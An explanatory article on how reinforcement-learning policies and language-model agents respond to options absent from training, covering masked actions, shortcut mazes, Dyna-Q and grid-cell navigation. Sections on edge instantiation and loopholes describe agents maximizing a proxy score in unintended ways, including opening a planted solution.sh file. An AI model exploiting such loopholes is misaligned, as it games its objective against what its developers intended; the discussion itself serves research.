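# How trained agents respond to options absent from training: reinforcement-learning policies and language-model agents

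## What does it mean for an option to be absent from training?

An artificial agent is a computer program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. Developers usually train an agent in one environment and then run it in another, where it may be able to do things that were impossible in training, such as going through an open door, using an extra tool or reading the answer in a file. Some trained agents find and use these new options, while others carry on as they did in training. This difference affects how well an agent copes outside the laboratory. It also matters for AI safety, where one worry is that a capable agent will find a way of scoring well that its designers never considered.

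### A maze with a locked door

For example, an agent in a small maze might have two routes to a goal. The long route goes round the outside and takes forty steps. The short one takes ten, but it runs through a door that stays locked throughout training. At every step the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It loses 0.01 points per step and gains 1 point for reaching the goal, so the long route yields 0.60 points and the short one would yield 0.90 if the door were open.

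Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that use trial and error to increase an agent's total reward, the points it receives for its actions. After the agent acts, the training program makes the actions that led to more reward more likely in future. The agent must sometimes explore, which means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn about them. Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it observes into a choice of action. Researchers write the policy as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training makes many small adjustments to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

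When training ends, developers typically freeze the weights, so nothing that happens afterward changes the network. The agent still responds to what it sees, and a network with some memory can also respond to what it saw a minute ago. Suppose somebody then unlocks the door and puts the agent back on its usual starting square. Will the agent take the short route when the long one still works as well as before?

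In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) trained an agent in a maze where the corridors on the shortest route were shut at both ends, so the agent could neither enter them nor see inside. At test time, every door opened once the agent had reached the goal for the first time, and the weights stayed frozen. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning has an older, similar example called the "Shortcut Maze", as IntroRL's *Chapter 8 Planning & Learning* notes. In the version that Weatherwax reproduced, the shortcut opens at the 3,000th time step, while the agent is still learning. The interesting question there is how soon the agent finds the new route, which an agent with frozen weights may never do.

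A language-model agent would meet the same maze as text. At its core is a large language model, a network that has learned to predict text, and a surrounding program passes the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model writes a command, the program runs it and adds the output to the record, and the loop repeats. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automated research in cosmology, writes the policy of such an agent as

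a_t ~ π( · | G, T, C_{t−1} )

where a_t is the action at step t, G the goal, T the available tools and C_{t−1} the context, meaning the text the agent has in front of it before that step. The model's own weights usually stay frozen during use, as in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026), where an agent works out the rules of a business system by experiment and keeps them in a separate written list. In-context adaptation is a change of behaviour that comes from what the agent has read, tried or reasoned during use, with the weights left alone. A fixed policy is one that does none of this and responds to the current situation by trained habit.

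The open door is an affordance. The American psychologist James J. Gibson coined the word in 1966 for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. In Gibson's sense, an affordance depends on the animal's body (a crawling infant cannot climb a step a metre high), but it exists even if nobody has noticed it. In software, an affordance is something an environment lets an agent do, whether or not the agent has ever done it. A new option is an affordance that was either unavailable during training or available but never used by the agent.

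The second half of that definition matters because it distinguishes a locked maze door from one that was open throughout training but that the agent never happened to go through in its early exploration. In both cases, the reward would have taught the agent nothing about the corridor beyond, but more exploration would have fixed this only if the door was open.

Absence also comes in degrees. In the maze of Banino and colleagues, other doors opened and closed at random each time the agent reached the goal during training. The agent therefore had plenty of experience with doors that were sometimes open, but none with the corridors that stayed closed throughout training. Whether "an open door" was absent from its training depends on whether the phrase means open doors in general or the doors to those corridors. This distinction is even harder to draw for a language model, which has read about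 many doors.

### Four kinds of new option

The simplest kind of new option is an action added to the action set. Suppose the maze agent gains a fourth button, "jump". This is awkward to set up for a policy trained by reinforcement learning, because the network normally has one output per action, and a network with three outputs cannot choose a fourth. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022), a grid world for testing how agents respond to sudden changes, keeps the number of actions constant, but an action that did nothing before a change can start to do something after it. Language-model agents don't have this problem, because the list of tools is part of the text they read. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on coding tasks with only a command line, then tested it with a file-editing tool that had never appeared in the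 fine-tuning. They suspect that the model's habits with the tool came from its earlier training on text, so an option absent from fine-tuning may still have appeared earlier in training.

An old action can also have a new effect, even when the set of actions stays the same. In the original grid world, stepping into lava ends the episode with no reward. In one of the changes that Balloch and colleagues provide, lava becomes harmless, and a path across it may bypass the doors. In another, the forward command moves the agent two squares instead of one.

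Balloch and colleagues sort such changes by their effect on the best solution. A barrier makes it longer, a shortcut makes it shorter, and a "delta" keeps its length the same but changes what the agent has to do, as when a door needs a different key. For new options, the important contrast is between barriers and shortcuts. A barrier tends to make the old behaviour fail, which lowers the reward, while a shortcut leaves the old behaviour working. If a door that used to need a key is now unlocked, an agent that has stopped exploring may keep fetching the key indefinitely and collect its usual reward every time.

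Sometimes the actions and their effects are all familiar and only the sequence is new, as with the route through a door that had always stood open. Taken literally, this category includes almost any long stretch of behaviour. The agents of Banino and colleagues chose among six actions, which allows 6^20, or about 3.7 × 10^15, different sequences of twenty steps, while the training run reported for their multi-room maze lasted 10^9 steps. A new sequence is worth calling an option only when it leads somewhere the practised sequences do not, or gets there more efficiently. Engländer and colleagues include such a case for language models: an encrypted file holds the solution to a task, and a second file explains how to decrypt it. Reading a file, decrypting one and following the steps inside are all ordinary things to do at a command line, but the agent has to combine them.

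Finally, new information can create an option without changing the available actions or their effects. In the simplest version of the same experiments, Engländer and colleagues placed a complete solution in the agent's working directory as a file called solution.sh. The agent could always open files, and the new option was to open one that contained the solution.

Real cases mix these categories, as the maze door does. Moving forward at the threshold used to do nothing and now takes the agent through the door, so it is an old action with a new effect. Walking down the corridor afterward is a new sequence of actions.

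### From existing to being used

An agent can fail to use an option in several ways, and from a distance they look the same. It helps to separate three steps. The agent has to notice the option, judge it worthwhile and then take it. The chance that it uses the option is

P(use) = P(notice) × P(judge worthwhile given noticed) × P(take given judged worthwhile)

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds as long as the agent never uses an option without passing through the earlier steps. (A random exploratory move that carries the maze agent through the door would be an exception.) If the three probabilities were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, for example, the agent would use the door 36% of the time. Someone who sees only that figure cannot tell which step is weak, and therefore which one to improve. Perfect noticing would raise it only to 40%, but perfect judgement would raise it to 72%.

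An agent can fail to notice that a new option is available. If the maze agent turns off before the door comes into view, its network never receives the open door as input. Some changes can't be seen even at close range. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), which uses the same grid world, points out that the agent cannot observe changes to the environment directly and has to experience them. Harmless lava looks like deadly lava, so the agent can discover that it is safe only by stepping on it, which a policy that has learned to avoid lava tends not to do.

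Text can be in a language model's context without affecting what the model does next. Engländer and colleagues count a solution as "discovered" when a command brings it into the agent's context, and as "interacted with" when a later command refers to it. They had another language model read the runs in which an agent discovered the solution but did not interact with it, and sort them into five classes. In the first, the agent's written reasoning never mentions the solution, which is best read as a failure to notice it. Three more are failures, or at least refusals, at the stage of judgement: the agent mentions the solution but makes no plan to look at it, suspects a trap, or says it would rather solve the task by its own method. In the fifth, the agent plans to look at the solution but never does, which is a failure to take it.

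One of their examples shows how hard it can be to separate the first two steps. An agent has to send a phone message to certain roommates and friends. It lists the available apps, and "solution" appears between a note-taking app and one for splitting bills. The agent's next thought is about the phone app. Because the agent has written the word "solution", the sorting model classes this as acknowledgement without investigation, but one could argue that the agent never noticed it in the relevant sense. A model might also notice a file without writing about it, so its written reasoning is only an approximate guide to what it noticed.

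A maze policy that turns images straight into action probabilities never weighs one route against another, so "judgement" is a poor description of what it does. For such a policy, the three steps describe behaviour: whether the open door changes the network's output, whether the change favours the door, and whether the agent gets through. The agent can fail at the third step alone. When the forward command starts to move the agent two squares, Balloch and colleagues expect the old policy to have more trouble controlling the agent, which may head for the right doorway and overshoot it.

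"Worthwhile" is also ambiguous, because it doesn't specify by whose standard. Opening solution.sh would raise the agent's score on the task, but the person who set the task might not approve, and an agent might decline to open the file for that reason.

### Edge instantiation

Developers often train or tell an agent to raise a proxy objective, a score that stands in for what they want. A loophole is a new option that raises this score in a way the developers did not intend.

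Edge instantiation is the hypothesis that most objectives people might write down or teach reach their maximum at an edge of the space of solutions, at something that looks to a human like a "weird extreme". Yudkowsky describes it in *Edge instantiation*, a wiki entry last edited in March 2016. The standard example began with Bill Hibbard's suggestion that AI systems could have the goal of making humans smile. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could get the most smiling faces by making each one the size of a molecule and filling the reachable universe with them. The objective rewards the number of faces but doesn't constrain their size, so maximizing the number means making each face as small as possible. In another example, an agent that has to fill a cauldron, and scores higher the more water it adds, floods the workshop. On this view, searching for the highest score tends to lead away from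 the ordinary cases that people had in mind.

The hypothesis concerns agents that optimise, and adding a new option can help test whether an agent does. An optimiser with a set of options A and a score F chooses the option a* with the highest F. If an option b is added with F(b) > F(a*), the optimiser should choose b. In the maze, an agent that took the 0.60 route because nothing better was available should move to the 0.90 route when the door opens. Yudkowsky's context change problem assumes an agent that switches in this way. An agent with only ordinary means of making people smile will appear to work as intended, but may switch to an extreme solution once it has the means to carry it out.

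In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use the same idea to define agents as systems that "would adapt their policy" if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right to find cheese. It ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left with probability 0.30. If the probability that the cheese is on the right drops to 0.1, the two results swap and the mouse should go left, provided it is aware of the change. By this standard, Kenton and colleagues do not in general count a frozen reinforcement-learning policy as an agent, but they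 do count the whole training process, because it would have produced a different policy in a different world. Most engineers use the word more loosely and call the frozen policy an agent too.

The requirement that the agent be aware of the option limits what any such test can establish. Walking past the open door is little evidence that an agent isn't an optimiser if it never saw the door. The evidence is much stronger if the agent saw the door, had what it needed to work out where it led, and still took the longer route.

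## Why does a policy trained by reward ignore an option it never took?

Reinforcement learning learns from the rewards that follow the agent's own actions, so training provides no direct evidence about an option the agent never took. The option's probability still changes, but only as a side effect of what the agent learns about other actions, and it usually falls.

The details depend on the algorithm. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly, while value-based methods estimate the reward each action leads to and favour the action with the highest estimate.

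### One update of a policy

For each action i, the policy network outputs a number z_i, called a logit. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

π(i) = e^{z_i} / Σ_k e^{z_k}

Only the differences between logits matter, since adding 1,000 to all of them changes nothing. To make action i more likely, the training program needs to know how log π(i) responds to each logit z_j. Taking logs gives log π(i) = z_i − log Σ_k e^{z_k}. The derivative of the first term is 1 if i and j are the same action and 0 otherwise, and the derivative of the second is e^{z_j} / Σ_k e^{z_k}, which is just π(j). So

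∂ log π(i) / ∂z_j = 1[i = j] − π(j)

After the agent takes action i, the program adds αA(1[i = j] − π(j)) to every logit z_j. The step size is α, and the advantage A is how much better the result was than a baseline, such as the average result so far. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) derives this rule for an agent that faces the same choice repeatedly. In a deep network, the program passes the same quantity back through the weights.

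Suppose the maze agent starts with all three logits at 0, so turning left, turning right and moving forward each have probability 1/3. It moves forward, and the advantage is 1. With a step size of 1, the logit for forward rises by 1 − 1/3 = 0.67 and each of the others falls by 0.33. The probability of moving forward is now about 0.58, and the probabilities of turning left and turning right are about 0.21 each. The agent has learned nothing about turning, but turning left and turning right have each lost more than a third of their probability because the probabilities must add up to one.

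When a result is worse than the baseline, the advantage is negative and the update does the opposite, making the action taken less likely and raising the logits of all the others. If the baseline equals the average result of the actions the agent has tried, the increases and decreases cancel out over many updates, and the logit of an untried action hardly moves. Its probability still falls, because the logit of the best tried action keeps rising.

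### An action masked throughout training

Now suppose the network had a fourth output from the start, for the "jump" button, but the training program masked it out. Masking replaces an action's logit with a huge negative number before the softmax, which makes the action's probability practically zero. That number is a constant, so no gradient reaches the original logit. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four equal logits and a reward of 1 for the first action. The gradient is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) without a mask and (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33) with the third action masked.

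The logit for jump therefore stays at 0, where it started. The changes to the other three always add up to zero, so if forward climbs to 6 and the two turns do equally badly, the turns end at −3 each. If somebody then removes the mask, the probability of jumping is

π(jump) = e^0 / (e^6 + 2e^{−3} + e^0) ≈ 1/405 ≈ 0.25%

An agent that samples its actions from the policy would jump about once in every 400 visits to that spot, and with frozen weights it would learn nothing from the jump. A greedy agent, which always takes the most probable action, would never jump there. Neither rate depends on what jumping does, so both would be the same even if jumping carried the agent straight to the goal.

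Oddly, the masked action ends up better placed than the actions that the agent tried and that did badly. In this example, jump is twenty times as likely as either turn. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which applies these methods to factory scheduling, notes the same asymmetry: an unsuccessful action gets pushed down, while a masked one gets no push at all. (In a real network the masked logit can drift, because the network computes it from features that all the actions share, but no reward steers the drift.)

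A quarter of one per cent per action adds up when there are many actions. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game, where the agent must pick the location of the unit it wants to command. The largest map has 576 locations, and usually only two hold a unit the agent can use. During training, the mask hid the rest. When the researchers removed it afterward, the agents picked an unusable location about 64 times per episode on the smallest map and 150 times on the largest, in episodes of at most 200 steps. Their average reward fell from 40 with the mask to 33.5 on the smallest map and 17.4 on the largest.

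The softmax formula gives a rough idea of why. With 574 masked actions at logit 0 and one trained action at logit 6 (e^6 ≈ 403), the masked actions have a combined probability of 574 / (574 + 403), or 59%, although each has a probability of only about 0.1%. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe collapse in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, where the average score of one kind of agent fell from 45.6 to −0.9 without the mask. These agents took the newly available actions but picked them blindly, and nearly all of the actions were useless.

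### Values that nothing corrects

Value-based methods keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. The best-known is Q-learning. When the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in situation s′, the program makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rewards count. If the estimates are entries in a table, the update changes only the entry for the action that the agent took. As Sutton and Barto point out for a closely related method, an agent that always follows the same policy gathers no returns for the other actions, and its estimates for them never improve.

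The entry for the masked jump button keeps its initial value. If that value is 0 and the long route is worth 0.60, a greedy agent never jumps. But the initial value is arbitrary. In one experiment, Sutton and Barto set all the initial estimates to 5, far above any realistic reward, so that trying an action would lower its estimate and lead the agent to try the others. An agent that started this way with jump masked out would still have a 5 in that entry at the end of training. Once the mask was removed, it would jump at the first opportunity, and with frozen weights it would keep jumping whether or not this helped.

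The locked door is different because the agent may well have tried it. Suppose the door is directly in front of the starting square. During training, pushing against it wastes one step, after which the agent can still take the long route. The agent therefore correctly estimates the push at 0.59 and the first step of the long route at 0.60. When the door opens, the true value of moving forward rises to 0.90, but the table still holds 0.59. Because this is 0.01 below the estimate for the long route, a greedy agent will never try the door again.

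Further learning corrects the door's value only slowly. Many value-based agents explore by an ε-greedy rule, which takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimated value otherwise. With ε = 0.1 and three actions, the agent pushes the door about once in thirty visits. The first push that takes it through leads to a corridor whose entries are all still 0. With a step size of 1, the update replaces 0.59 with −0.01 + 0 = −0.01, so the door's value is now lower than it was when the door was locked. The value of the goal travels back along the route by one step per trip, so the agent would need about ten complete trips through the door, each begun by a random push, before the door's entry reached 0.90.

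### When a network overestimates what it has not tried

When an agent stores its value estimates in a table, the estimate for an action it never tries stays at its initial value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) proved a version of this in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* for agents that learn from a fixed record of past experience. For these agents, Q-learning finds the values that would be correct in an environment where any action missing from the record ends the episode and gives a reward equal to that action's initial value.

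A neural network shares weights across actions, so every update can also change its estimates for actions nobody has tried. Those estimates can take almost any value. Fujimoto and colleagues use the term extrapolation error for the unrealistic values that the network assigns to combinations of situation and action absent from its data.

The errors can mislead the agent even if they are not optimistic on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that taking the maximum over actions selects the most optimistic error, and the update then spreads that error to the estimates for earlier situations. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0, and the network's estimates for them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.77 on average. This is above the long route's 0.60, so the agent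 will often choose a worthless action over the long route.

Fujimoto and colleagues showed how badly this can harm learning in experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. In one experiment, two agents trained at the same time with the same algorithm and data, but only one chose the actions that produced the data. The other did much worse in every trial. In another experiment, an agent learned from a million steps taken by an expert. It soon began to prefer actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task.

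Part of the explanation is how common networks extrapolate. According to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), they tend to continue in a straight line beyond their data, so an estimate that is rising at the edge of the data keeps rising. In a Hopper dataset, the recorded actions averaged 0.62 of the largest possible size, while the actions that trained networks rated highest averaged 0.95. In two datasets in which a simulated ant walks through a maze, the recorded actions averaged 0.81 and the top-rated ones 0.98 or 0.99. The networks therefore gave their highest ratings to actions near the limit of what the robot could do, where they had little or no data. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that algorithms that ignore extrapolation error also do poorly on Atari games, where the agent chooses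 from a short list of buttons instead of making continuous movements.

All of these agents learned from fixed data. An agent that acts while it learns can correct an overrated action by trying it, getting less reward than expected and lowering its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that the error may even help such an agent by making it explore. A value network with frozen weights can't make this correction. It may rate a newly unmasked action too low and never take it, or too high and take it every time, in either case without having learned what the action does. Policies therefore tend to ignore untried options but don't always do so. The tendency is most reliable for policy-gradient methods and for tables with modest initial values.

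### The shortcut maze

The agents described so far learn only from what happens to them. An agent that plans might do better, since it could work out that a new route is shorter without walking it ten times. Sutton and Barto tested this with Dyna-Q, an agent that learns a model of its environment and uses it to practise.

At each step, Dyna-Q does the following:

1. It takes an action, usually the one with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one.
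2. It updates the estimate for that action by Q-learning.
3. It records in its model the reward and the next square that followed.
4. It picks a situation and action at random from those it has already experienced, looks up the recorded result and makes the same Q-learning update as if this had just happened. It repeats this a set number of times.

The fourth step, planning, speeds up learning. In a maze with 47 squares, an agent without planning took about 25 episodes to find a near-optimal route, while an agent that made 50 planning updates per step took three.

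In the shortcut maze, a barrier separates the start from the goal, and at first the only way past it is around the left end. Dyna-Q learns this route. After 3,000 steps, the experimenters open a shorter path at the right end and leave the old one open. Dyna-Q continues to act, learn and plan for another 3,000 steps but never switches to the shortcut.

The agent keeps avoiding the right end because of its model, which stores the last observed result for each action in each square. For the squares at the right end, that result is that the agent bumped into the barrier and stayed where it was. This record was accurate when the agent made it but is wrong after the change. Planning still uses it, so each round of planning again assigns a low value to going right, and more planning makes the agent less likely to go back and check. Random exploration is too weak to make up for this, because the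 agent would have to take several steps in a row against its own estimates. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the chance of any particular non-preferred action is 2.5%, and the chance of five specific ones in a row is about one in 100 million.

Sutton and Barto contrast this with a maze in which a short path closes after 1,000 steps and a longer one opens. Dyna-Q heads for the old path, finds it blocked, corrects its model and eventually discovers the longer one. An agent discovers that its model is too optimistic by acting on it, but a model that is too pessimistic keeps the agent away from the places where it would discover the mistake.

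A modified agent, Dyna-Q+, does find the shortcut. It keeps track of τ, the number of time steps since it last tried each action in each square. In planning, it replaces the recorded reward r with

r + κ√τ

where κ is a small constant. The bonus exists only in the simulated experience, and it grows the longer the agent leaves an action untested. Dyna-Q+ also differs in that its planning may include actions it has never tried from a given square. The model starts by assuming that such an action leads back to the same square and earns nothing, so the bonus is all that recommends it.

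A tiny κ can be enough to make the agent retest a move at the barrier. If the model predicts that the move leaves the agent in place, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly in simulation. With a discount factor of 0.95, endless repetition is worth κ√τ / (1 − 0.95), or 20κ√τ, where τ is the number of steps since the move was last tried. For κ = 0.001, this is 0.2 after 100 steps and 1.1 after 3,000 steps, and the second value exceeds the reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Planning passes this value back to the neighbouring squares, as it would for a real reward, so the agent can plan the whole series of moves to the barrier. When it tries the move, τ returns to zero. If the barrier is still in place, the bonus disappears and takes time to build up again. If there is a gap, the model records the move through it, and planning can connect that move to the goal.

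The bonus has a drawback, because most of these tests find nothing. In this maze, however, it helped even before the shortcut opened. *Reinforcement Learning—HW 8 Solution* (2020), from a university course, attributes this to the extra exploration, which probably helped Dyna-Q+ improve on its first route sooner. Dyna-Q+ also depends on continued learning. If its designers froze its estimates after 3,000 steps, it would keep to the left-hand route, as Dyna-Q does.

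An agent that uses neural networks instead of tables can notice a change and still fail to adapt to it. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) studies agents that observe a change in one part of an environment and have to adjust their behaviour elsewhere. These agents train their models on stored past experience. If they keep the old data, it conflicts with the new data, but if they discard it, the network forgets places the agent has not visited lately. The paper proposes deleting only the old data near new observations. With this change, three deep planning agents, including a deep version of Dyna-Q, could adapt when the reward changed in one place. In similar tests, *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) also found that an ordinary deep Dyna-Q agent failed to adapt, and that agents with partial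 models of the environment adapted faster than one using the deletion method.

### An old action in a new place

A masked button is easier to analyse than an open door. To go through the door, the maze agent only needs to move forward, which it has done many thousands of times. The policy gives moving forward a high probability in some situations and a low one in others, so whether the agent is likely to go through depends on which of these situations the network treats as similar to the open door.

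Zabounidis and colleagues analysed this for policy-gradient methods. Updates carry no direct signal about a situation that the agent has never visited, so the policy there changes only through weights that it shares with visited situations. They write the logit for action a as

z_a(s) = φ(s) · w_a

where φ(s) is a list of features describing the situation and w_a is a list of weights for the action. When an update lowers the logit of an action in one situation, it also lowers it in any other situation with overlapping features. If the action is useless everywhere the agent has been and the features overlap, its probability in the new situation is at most e^{−K}/n, where n is the number of actions and K is a total that grows with each update. The proof assumes that the features stay fixed, which they do not in a deep network.

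The same pattern still appeared in their experiments. In Craftax, the "descend" action works only on a staircase. An untrained agent standing on one chooses it with probability 1/43, or about 0.023. Within 50 million frames of training without masks, that probability fell below 0.0001. In a simpler game, the probability of opening a door when standing next to a closed one fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. So the agents learned not to open doors where there were none, and the habit carried over to places where there was one. The probability of descending began to recover once the agents had reached staircases often enough to learn what the action was worth, but it stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. An agent whose weights were frozen during that period would have continued to avoid descending.

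Shared features can also make an agent more likely to take a new option. Suppose the maze agent has learned two habits. In an open corridor, the logits are 6 for forward and −3 for each turn. At a locked door, they are 6 for turning left, towards the long route, and −3 for the other two actions. Suppose also that these two situations have no features in common, and that the network represents an open door as 0.8 times the corridor's features plus 0.3 times the locked door's. The logit for forward is then 0.8 × 6 − 0.3 × 3 = 3.9, and the logits for left and right are −0.6 and −3.3, so the agent goes through the door with probability 99%. If the proportions are reversed, the logits for forward and left swap and the probability is 1%.

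The reward for taking the shortcut is not part of this calculation. An agent that goes through the open door does so because the door resembles a corridor, and it would do the same if the door led to a dead end. Training on the long route does not determine which mixture the network learns, because that door is never open during training. Experience with other doors, which Banino and colleagues' agent had, can affect how an agent responds to this one.

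## What have deep reinforcement-learning agents done when a shortcut opened?

Banino and colleagues ran the closest test of the locked-door problem. They sealed the shortest corridors of a maze throughout training, then opened them for the test. Only one of the three agents they compared took the new route. Later experiments cover more agents and environments, but most are harder to interpret.

### The double E-maze

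The maze has a central room with three corridors on either side, and the goal is at the bottom left or the bottom right. The bottom corridor on each side is the shortest way to the goal, and it stayed sealed. Of the other two, only one was open at a time. After training, each agent played 100 test episodes of 5,400 steps (90 seconds) each. Each time it reached the goal, it scored and restarted from the central room.

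The three agents had the same kind of vision and memory but differed in the location information they received. The plain one, trained with a standard algorithm called A3C, had to work out where it was from what it saw. The other two also received a code for their current location and a code for the place where they had last found the goal. One agent's codes imitated place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is near a particular spot. The other's came from a separate network that had learned to track the agent's position from its movements. Units in this network had come to respond at regularly spaced points across the floor, much like grid cells in mammals' brains.

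While the short corridors were sealed, the grid-cell and place-cell agents did about equally well, and both did far better than A3C. When the corridors opened, the grid-cell agent used them, but the other two kept to the longer route they had learned.

Banino and colleagues report effect sizes, which are the difference between two agents' average scores divided by the pooled standard deviation. The effect size between the grid-cell and place-cell agents was 0.27 with the corridors sealed and 1.89 with them open. If scores are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen episode of the grid-cell agent would score higher than one of the place-cell agent 58% of the time with the corridors sealed and 91% of the time with them open.

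The scores alone don't show which agents took the shortcut. The place-cell agent outscored A3C in the test with an effect size of 14.87, even though both kept to the long route, so general navigation skill accounts for much of the score. The agents' paths are better evidence. The scores also average an agent's first trip through a new corridor with its later ones. All three agents had some memory, so one that entered the corridor by accident could have returned to it for the rest of the episode.

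The researchers' second test used a version of the "sunburst" maze, which the psychologist Edward Tolman described in 1948. Five evenly spaced corridors separate the start from the goal, each with a door at the near end. Only one door is open until the agent first reaches the goal, and then all five open. The grid-cell agent preferred the doors that led most directly to the goal. It averaged 124.1 points, compared with 60.9 for the place-cell agent and 59.7 for A3C.

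This is weaker evidence, because these agents had trained in other mazes where the doors kept changing, so they had plenty of practice using newly opened doors. The grid-cell agent also scored much higher in those training mazes, averaging 284.3 against 90.5 for the place-cell agent and 48.7 for A3C. Its lead there was proportionally larger than in the sunburst maze. The sunburst scores may therefore reflect a general skill with doors more than a specific ability to take new routes.

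### Why a direction to the goal favours an unvisited corridor

*Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (Banino, Kumaran and colleagues, 2018) explains the agent's shortcuts by proposing that it stores the grid code of the goal when it first finds it. On this account, the agent compares the stored code with the code for its current location on later trips, which gives the straight-line distance and direction to the goal.

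A simplified example in one dimension shows how this could work. Suppose one group of grid units repeats its activity every 4 metres and another every 5. An agent at position 2 then has the code (2, 2), the remainders after division by 4 and by 5, and a goal at position 9 has the code (1, 4). Subtracting the agent's code from the goal's gives (−1, 2), which is equivalent to (3, 2) because −1 and 3 are the same point on a cycle of 4. Between −9 and 10 metres, the only displacement with those remainders is 7, so the goal is 7 metres ahead. A trained network need not do this arithmetic explicitly, but the result depends only on the two codes, so the agent needs no experience of the ground between itself and the goal.

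Place cells make the comparison harder. Two distant spots activate different cells, so their codes show that the spots differ but not how far apart they are. The network would have to learn from experience how such places relate, and it has no experience of a sealed corridor.

The agent can learn from its other trips that moving towards the goal usually leads to reward. A step at an angle θ to the goal's direction shortens the remaining distance by about cos θ steps, so a corridor pointing 20° away from the goal brings the agent 0.94 of a step closer with each step, while one pointing 100° away takes it 0.17 of a step farther. When the sealed corridor opens, the corridor is new to the agent, but an opening in the direction of the goal is a familiar input that has often led to reward. On this account, the agent has not worked out that the corridor is a shortcut, and a dead end pointing the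 same way would probably attract it just as much, at least on the first visit.

Several experiments support this explanation, although none took place in the double E-maze. In a square arena with an unmarked goal, Banino and colleagues replaced the stored goal code with the code for a random location, and the agent went straight to that location and circled it. An agent trained without a goal code did no better than A3C. Silencing the quarter of the units that most resembled grid cells lowered the average score to 126.1, compared with 152.5 when the researchers silenced a random quarter. They could also read the distance and direction to the goal more accurately from the grid-cell agent's memory than from the place-cell agent's.

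A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can also take a route it has not tried. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) tests a transformer trained to learn new grid worlds from the experience in its context. In the shortcut tests, that experience was one fixed path to the goal. Across two layouts, each with 100 sets of sensory inputs, the model sometimes took a shorter path. The context did not include this shortcut, but the model may have learned to take similar ones while training in other grid worlds.

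### How often the shortcut was open in training

Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied shortcuts that were open some of the time. Their agent starts at a random spot in a square arena and has to reach an invisible target at the end of a corridor. It can enter the corridor by a long route or, in some episodes, by a shorter one through a gap in the wall. In the other episodes, a pink section of wall fills the gap. The agent learns by PPO, a policy-gradient method, and earns 1 point for reaching the target within 200 steps.

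The researchers trained each agent with a fixed probability p that the gap would be open in any episode. At 36 points during training, they froze a copy of the agent and tested it in 50 episodes with the gap open and 50 with it closed. Every agent soon learned the long way. When p was 0.3 or higher, the agents eventually used the open gap nearly 100% of the time. When p was 0.1, they used it only about half the time, even six million training steps after they began to reach the target fairly regularly.

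This may be because the incentive to learn the shortcut grows with p, the share of episodes in which the gap is open. If using the open gap improves the agent's discounted reward by G, an agent that always goes the long way loses an average of pG per episode. The incentive is therefore three times as large at p = 0.3 as at p = 0.1, and zero at p = 0. The results start at p = 0.1, so they don't cover p = 0. But even when the gap was open in only a tenth of their episodes, agents learned to use it in about half of those episodes.

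The same experiment bears on whether an agent notices the shortcut. Liu and Borisyuk measured how much the activity of units in the agent's memory layer differed between episodes with the pink wall and episodes with the gap. Early in training, agents with a low p, which saw the wall most often, kept more of this response to it, but agents with a higher p overtook them as they learned to use the gap. A strong response to the wall seems to have developed mainly because the agents' choice of route depended on it. So in a trained network, noticing an option is not entirely separate from judging it worthwhile, because reward affects which parts of the input the network represents.

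### When the agent can still learn

Even an agent that keeps learning after its environment changes can miss a new shortcut. In experiments for *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, Balloch trained agents in a maze with deadly lava, then made the lava harmless, which opened a shorter path. All the agents used PPO, most with an added exploration method, but only some found the path. NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights, failed here despite adapting well to several other changes. DIAYN, which encourages an agent to develop a range of distinct behaviours, did well. Balloch suggests that agents can miss a shortcut because it causes no drop in reward, so nothing prompts them to explore more.

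Special exploration methods did not always improve results. On a measure that averages the reward before and after the change, PPO without one scored 0.966, almost the same as DIAYN's 0.970. NoisyNets averaged 0.769, with large differences between runs. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), an earlier paper on this work, also reports that in grid worlds the methods that learned the original task fastest tended to adapt to changes more slowly.

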